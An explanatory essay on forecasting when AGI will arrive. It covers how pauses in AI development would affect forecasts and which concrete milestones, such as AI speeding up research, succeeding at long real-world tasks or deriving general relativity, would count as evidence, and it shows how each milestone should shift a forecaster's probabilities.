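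Companies find it hard to slow down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that every week a company waits, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more safety tests. The testers then said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI has also said in its safety rules since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

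A pause of a few weeks hardly affects a forecast that is uncertain by years. The effect of a longer pause depends on what stops. If companies stopped only their largest training runs, researchers could keep finding better algorithms and factories could keep making chips. Progress would then jump when training resumed, so AGI would be delayed by less than the length of the pause. Christiano wants to pause progress on the algorithms of leading models, which would prevent much of that jump.

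He also worries that a company might build a very powerful model, hold it back for safety and then lose it to thieves. A slowdown in one country would then do little to delay the same ability elsewhere. thezvi thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up during a pause, but agrees that theft could be a serious problem.

Readers who want a forecast for the actual world have to account for the fact that a slowdown is more likely if AI is progressing alarmingly fast. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody intervenes. She thinks there is a 40% chance that governments or companies would prevent it if it were on its way, but only a 10% chance that they would impose a slowdown if it weren't. The overall chance of a slowdown is 25%, so multiplying the 75% chance of no slowdown by 50% gives about 38%. The correct figure is 60% of 50%, or 30%, because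 most of the slowdowns happen in futures where TED-AI would otherwise have arrived before 2028.

A long slowdown would also leave much of the disagreement unresolved. If governments stopped the training of larger models in early 2027 and no SAR appeared that year, the AI Futures Project's forecast would not have failed, because it was conditional on there being no such slowdown. If there was still no AGI by the end of the decade, Marcus's prediction would have been right, but nobody could tell whether his reasons were.

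## Milestones that would count as evidence

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can look for an event that only one side expects soon. If it happens on time, the doubters should move their AGI dates earlier, and if it doesn't, the other side should move theirs later.

A milestone can count as evidence only if both sides know what event it refers to. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual State of AI Report, lists nine forecasts. Most describe something an outsider could look for, such as a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something, but one reads only "AGI 2027" and doesn't say what would count as AGI.

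The list doesn't define AGI. Its forecast has arguably already come true under the World Economic Forum's loose definition, but could fail under Hassabis's even if AI did every desk job in 2027. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that AGI already exists, but he meant an agent that could build a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

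### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone needs a fixed wording and deadline before the results come in. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery". Several groups then reported discoveries by AI, but people didn't agree on how significant they were, so the report gave the prediction half credit.

Someone with no stake in the result should do the scoring. The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. The record is unflattering, but some of the hits still look generous. It counted its forecast of the first 10-trillion-parameter model as a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated how to train models of that size, though a stricter judge might have required a finished model.

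The milestone should also be hard to train for. Keeping the tasks secret helps, and so does making them so varied that practising on some gives little advantage on the rest.

For a milestone to count as evidence, people also have to disagree beforehand about whether it will happen. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives a 90% chance that by March 2027 agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview has been well above eight hours since the spring of 2026. But someone who was 90% sure of this beforehand learns little from it. By Bayes' rule, it can raise their probability for another claim from 20% to at most 20 ÷ 0.9, or about 22%.

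### Chess and the Turing test

Chess met most of these conditions. Simon's forecast of a computer champion within ten years was precise, and the rules of chess determined the winner. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, according to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. The people who chose chess had wrongly assumed that a machine would have to think much as a person does to win.

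The Turing test failed in a similar way. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and GPT-4.5 for five minutes. The model had instructions to act like a person, and judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Imitating a person in a short chat is one of the things language models do best, so the result shows little about whether a model could do that person's job. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" because the public thinks AGI will be able to do most or all knowledge work.

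Critics can also change the standard after a machine has met it. Leslie (2026) observes in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* that sceptics used to say AI couldn't reason, but now that it solves famous mathematical problems, they say they meant something else by reasoning. He thinks AI's supporters are no better, because they answer every gap in its abilities with "Not yet."

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition of AGI. After an essay in *Nature* claimed that AGI had arrived, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay had weakened the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tasks don't show this.

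People can honestly think less of a test once a machine has passed it. Deep Blue's method was a good reason to stop treating chess as a measure of general intelligence. But an objection is more convincing if the critic made it beforehand. The forum sceptic did this in 2025 by writing that even 100% on ARC-AGI-2 wouldn't amount to AGI. People who propose a milestone should therefore write down what they will conclude if a machine reaches it.

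### AI that speeds up research or directs it

The milestone closest to happening is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy contains a version of this milestone, and based on METR's estimate, the company may already have reached it.

To persuade a doubter, the doubling in pace would have to last another year, appear at a second company, and come with evidence that outsiders can read. Part of this is already easy to check on Epoch AI's public index, where the best score was 167 in September 2026. At its recent rate, that score will reach about 185 at the end of 2027. If the whole industry doubled its pace from now on, it would reach about 200.

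The index can't show whether AI caused the change. A company could find out by giving its newest model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and making the others wait two months. The delay would hurt a company racing its competitors, but even a small trial would be better evidence than staff polls. A clear result would matter most to people who expect scarce computing power or harder problems to cancel out AI's help.

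A stricter milestone is for AI to complete research projects lasting several months without human direction. A good version is one of the State of AI Report's forecasts for 2027, which predicts that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given the same time and computing power. Without equal computing power, a company could win by running a hundred times as many experiments.

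AI is still some way from this, judging by Kirgis and colleagues' two cases. A better trial would use more projects and judges who don't know which work came from AI. If the judges preferred the AI team's choice of questions as well as its answers, people who think AI lacks research taste would have to change their minds.

### Ordinary work and learning on the job

Success on 80% of eight-hour tasks in real work would address the largest gap in the current evidence. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. LEAP's panel has forecast when AI will reach 80% on eight-hour software tasks, but a model could reach that level on well-defined tests long before it did so at work. The milestone should therefore use real requests from employees, including vague ones, and people should check the results. Reaching it would change the views of Naam and Kapoor,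 who doubt that test scores carry over to less defined work. It would matter less to the AI Futures Project, whose forecast already requires something similar to happen in 2027.

Learning is a separate problem. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis said today's AI has a "goldfish brain", because the information it looks up doesn't change it. The State of AI Report predicts that by 2027 an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. For example, an agent that failed at 40 of 100 requests in its first week would have to fail at no more than 20 of 100 new ones a month later.

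The two batches of requests would have to be equally hard. The simplest way to check is to give the second batch to an identical agent without the month of experience. If it also fails at only 20, the first agent learned nothing useful. Testing the experienced agent again after a month on other work would show whether it had kept the skill.

The forecast allows notes and searchable files, which some researchers consider mere workarounds for a lack of memory. But if notes halved the failure rate and the gain lasted, it would be hard to argue that a lack of permanent memory must hold AI back for decades.

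Google DeepMind's cognitive framework and Hendrycks and colleagues' 100-point scale both assess mental abilities separately. Such frameworks are most useful as evidence when they include an ability that has barely improved. A high score for storing new memories would be more important than a few more points for vision, which would be unsurprising.

### Deriving general relativity

The most ambitious milestone is Hassabis's test, in which an AI must work out general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, from what people knew in 1911. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI."

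Researchers have begun to build the models such a test needs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of historical text. They wrote a benchmark of 2,344 events to check that the model's knowledge covered events before its cutoff but not after. Leading models are trained on trillions of tokens, far more than survive from before 1913. If a historical model fails the test, the reason may be its small size and limited training text.

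*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes two other attempts. An independent researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed and seemed to imitate the style of old physics without understanding it. A team built the other model, which was supposed to contain no knowledge from after 1930 but could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later knowledge can leak in because historical archives contain wrong dates and scanning errors.

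Larger modern models write better than models trained only on old text, but their training data also covers what happened later. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language sources from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on old text were best at judging which answers were likely for the period. Commercial models wrote much better answers of their own, although no model was fully persuasive.

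The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions but couldn't come up with the assumptions themselves, because Einstein had so few observations to generalise from. But in 1907 Einstein published one of the most important assumptions, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, so training data up to 1911 would include it. Finding the final theory would still be extraordinary, but a cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better.

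Success would be very strong evidence. It would remove one of the main reasons Hassabis gives, and Marcus shares, for saying that today's systems aren't AGI. Failure would be weak evidence, because almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have done it either, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't require it.

Simpler tests of the same ability avoid leaked knowledge. 张 reports that the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, wrong law for each system. Researchers could also simulate worlds with invented laws, which could not have appeared in any model's training data.

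### Public bets and dated predictions

A bet shows how confident each side is. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, with ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs a 20 in 22, or 91%, chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

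Ordinary people can do some of the tasks, such as reading a novel and answering questions about it, but only exceptional people can do others. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if AI outperformed most professionals at most desk work. Eight successes, however, would seriously weaken Marcus's position.

At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". In September 2026 he put the number at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). That count already looked strict, and it is harder to defend now. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into code that a computer can check. The autumn's Lean proofs show that models can write such code on a huge scale. But the models had found most of those proofs themselves, and the task requires them to handle any published proof.

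Elon Musk predicted in August 2026 that AI would do "anything digital" better than people by the end of 2027. Marcus says he has twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet on such claims and received no reply. He offered Musk an earlier bet in 2022, which the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched. Its tasks include cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022).

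Erdil's predictions for 2027 also cover whether AI can play any video game on Steam, a large online shop for games, and whether a robot can do simple household tasks at human speed. Training an AI to play any game is hard because the thousands on Steam differ in their controls, goals and pace. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is a start, but those games are small. Robots seem much further behind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Fast progress on both would count against the view that AI's gains are confined to text and code.

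### Output per worker

The slowest milestone is a clear rise in output per worker. The blogger Freddie deBoer says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously once people can show him the effects. In February 2026, he proposed a bet on the following three years in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. zeshen, who sides with him on nearly all of it, lists some of the bet's conditions, including that the richest 1% will receive less than 35% of income and that graduates will still earn at least 30% more than people who finished only high school.

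Only an enormous change would break any of those conditions within three years, so a break would seriously weaken the case that these are normal economic times. If they all held, we could conclude little about AGI, because its effects on incomes could come years after it was built.

Output per hour is a more sensitive measure. If AI raised its annual growth from the normal 2% to 4%, output per hour would be about 10% above its old path after five years. No such rise has appeared so far. Marcus points to new San Francisco Federal Reserve estimates of weak productivity growth. A lasting rise would change the minds of people who expect AI to spread slowly, but it would probably come too late to help anyone forecast AGI.

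| Milestone | Who proposed it or a similar one | Position in December 2026 | Whose view success would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders confirm that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress for another year | Anthropic's safety policy | METR estimates a doubling at Anthropic; OpenAI reports a small increase | People who expect shortages or harder problems to cancel AI's help |
| AI directs research projects lasting months | State of AI Report | Human authors rejected the agents' work in both of Kirgis and colleagues' cases | People who think AI lacks research taste |
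| 80% success on eight-hour tasks in real work | LEAP, for software tasks | 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI | Naam and Kapoor |
| An agent learns a job over weeks and keeps the skill | State of AI Report | Forecast still open | People who think AI needs a new learning method |
| General relativity from knowledge up to 1911 | Hassabis | Small historical models mostly fail at similar tasks | Marcus and Zahavy |
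| Any game on Steam; household tasks by robot at human speed | Erdil | Success on small test games; robots far behind | People who think AI's gains are confined to text and code |
| Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus and Brundage | About zero, by Marcus's own count | Marcus |
| Human level on every separate mental ability | Google DeepMind; Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories | People who expect AI to stay uneven |
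| A lasting rise in output per worker | deBoer, through other economic measures | No clear rise | Narayanan and Kapoor |

### How much a milestone could change a forecast

These events would be stronger evidence than the volume of AI content, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is near. She thinks AI has a 60% chance of completing a months-long research project without direction by the end of 2027 if AGI is near, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If AI does complete such a project by then, the likelihood ratio of 6 raises her odds from 1:4 to 6:4, and so her forecast from 20% to 60%. The growth of AI-generated text, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, raised the same 20% to 21%.

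If the deadline passes without success, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, and her forecast falls to 10%, whereas success would raise it.

Success would be much weaker evidence if developers could reach the milestone by training a system on very similar projects. She might then give success a 40% chance even if AGI isn't near, so the ratio would be only 1.5 and success would raise her forecast to just 27%. She also shouldn't multiply the ratios for all nine milestones as if they were independent. A system that can direct months of research would probably do well on eight-hour tasks too, so the second success would add much less evidence than the first.

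### What would count against short timelines

The clearest evidence against an early date would be AI that completes longer and longer tasks on tests but gets no better at real work. Suppose that by the end of 2027 the best models manage 100-hour tasks on tests, but employees at AI companies still can't rely on them for more than an hour. Someone might give this outcome a 15% chance if a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will exist by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance otherwise. That ratio of 0.25 would lower a 50% forecast for a SAR by the end of 2028 to 20%. These numbers are illustrative too, but this kind of result is realistic, because OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October 2026.

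A return to the old pace at Anthropic would also count as evidence against general intelligence being near. So would another year in which agents did no better on a customer's new tasks after a month of experience than on the first day.

Some predictions have deadlines against which they can be checked. The Free Press Journal reports that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by January 2028. The AI Futures Project forecast a SAR in 2027, so its deadline is a month earlier. If nobody slows AI down and neither system exists by then, both forecasts will have failed. How far the forecasters should then move their dates will depend on whether AI came close, for example by running most research projects but still needing people to choose them.
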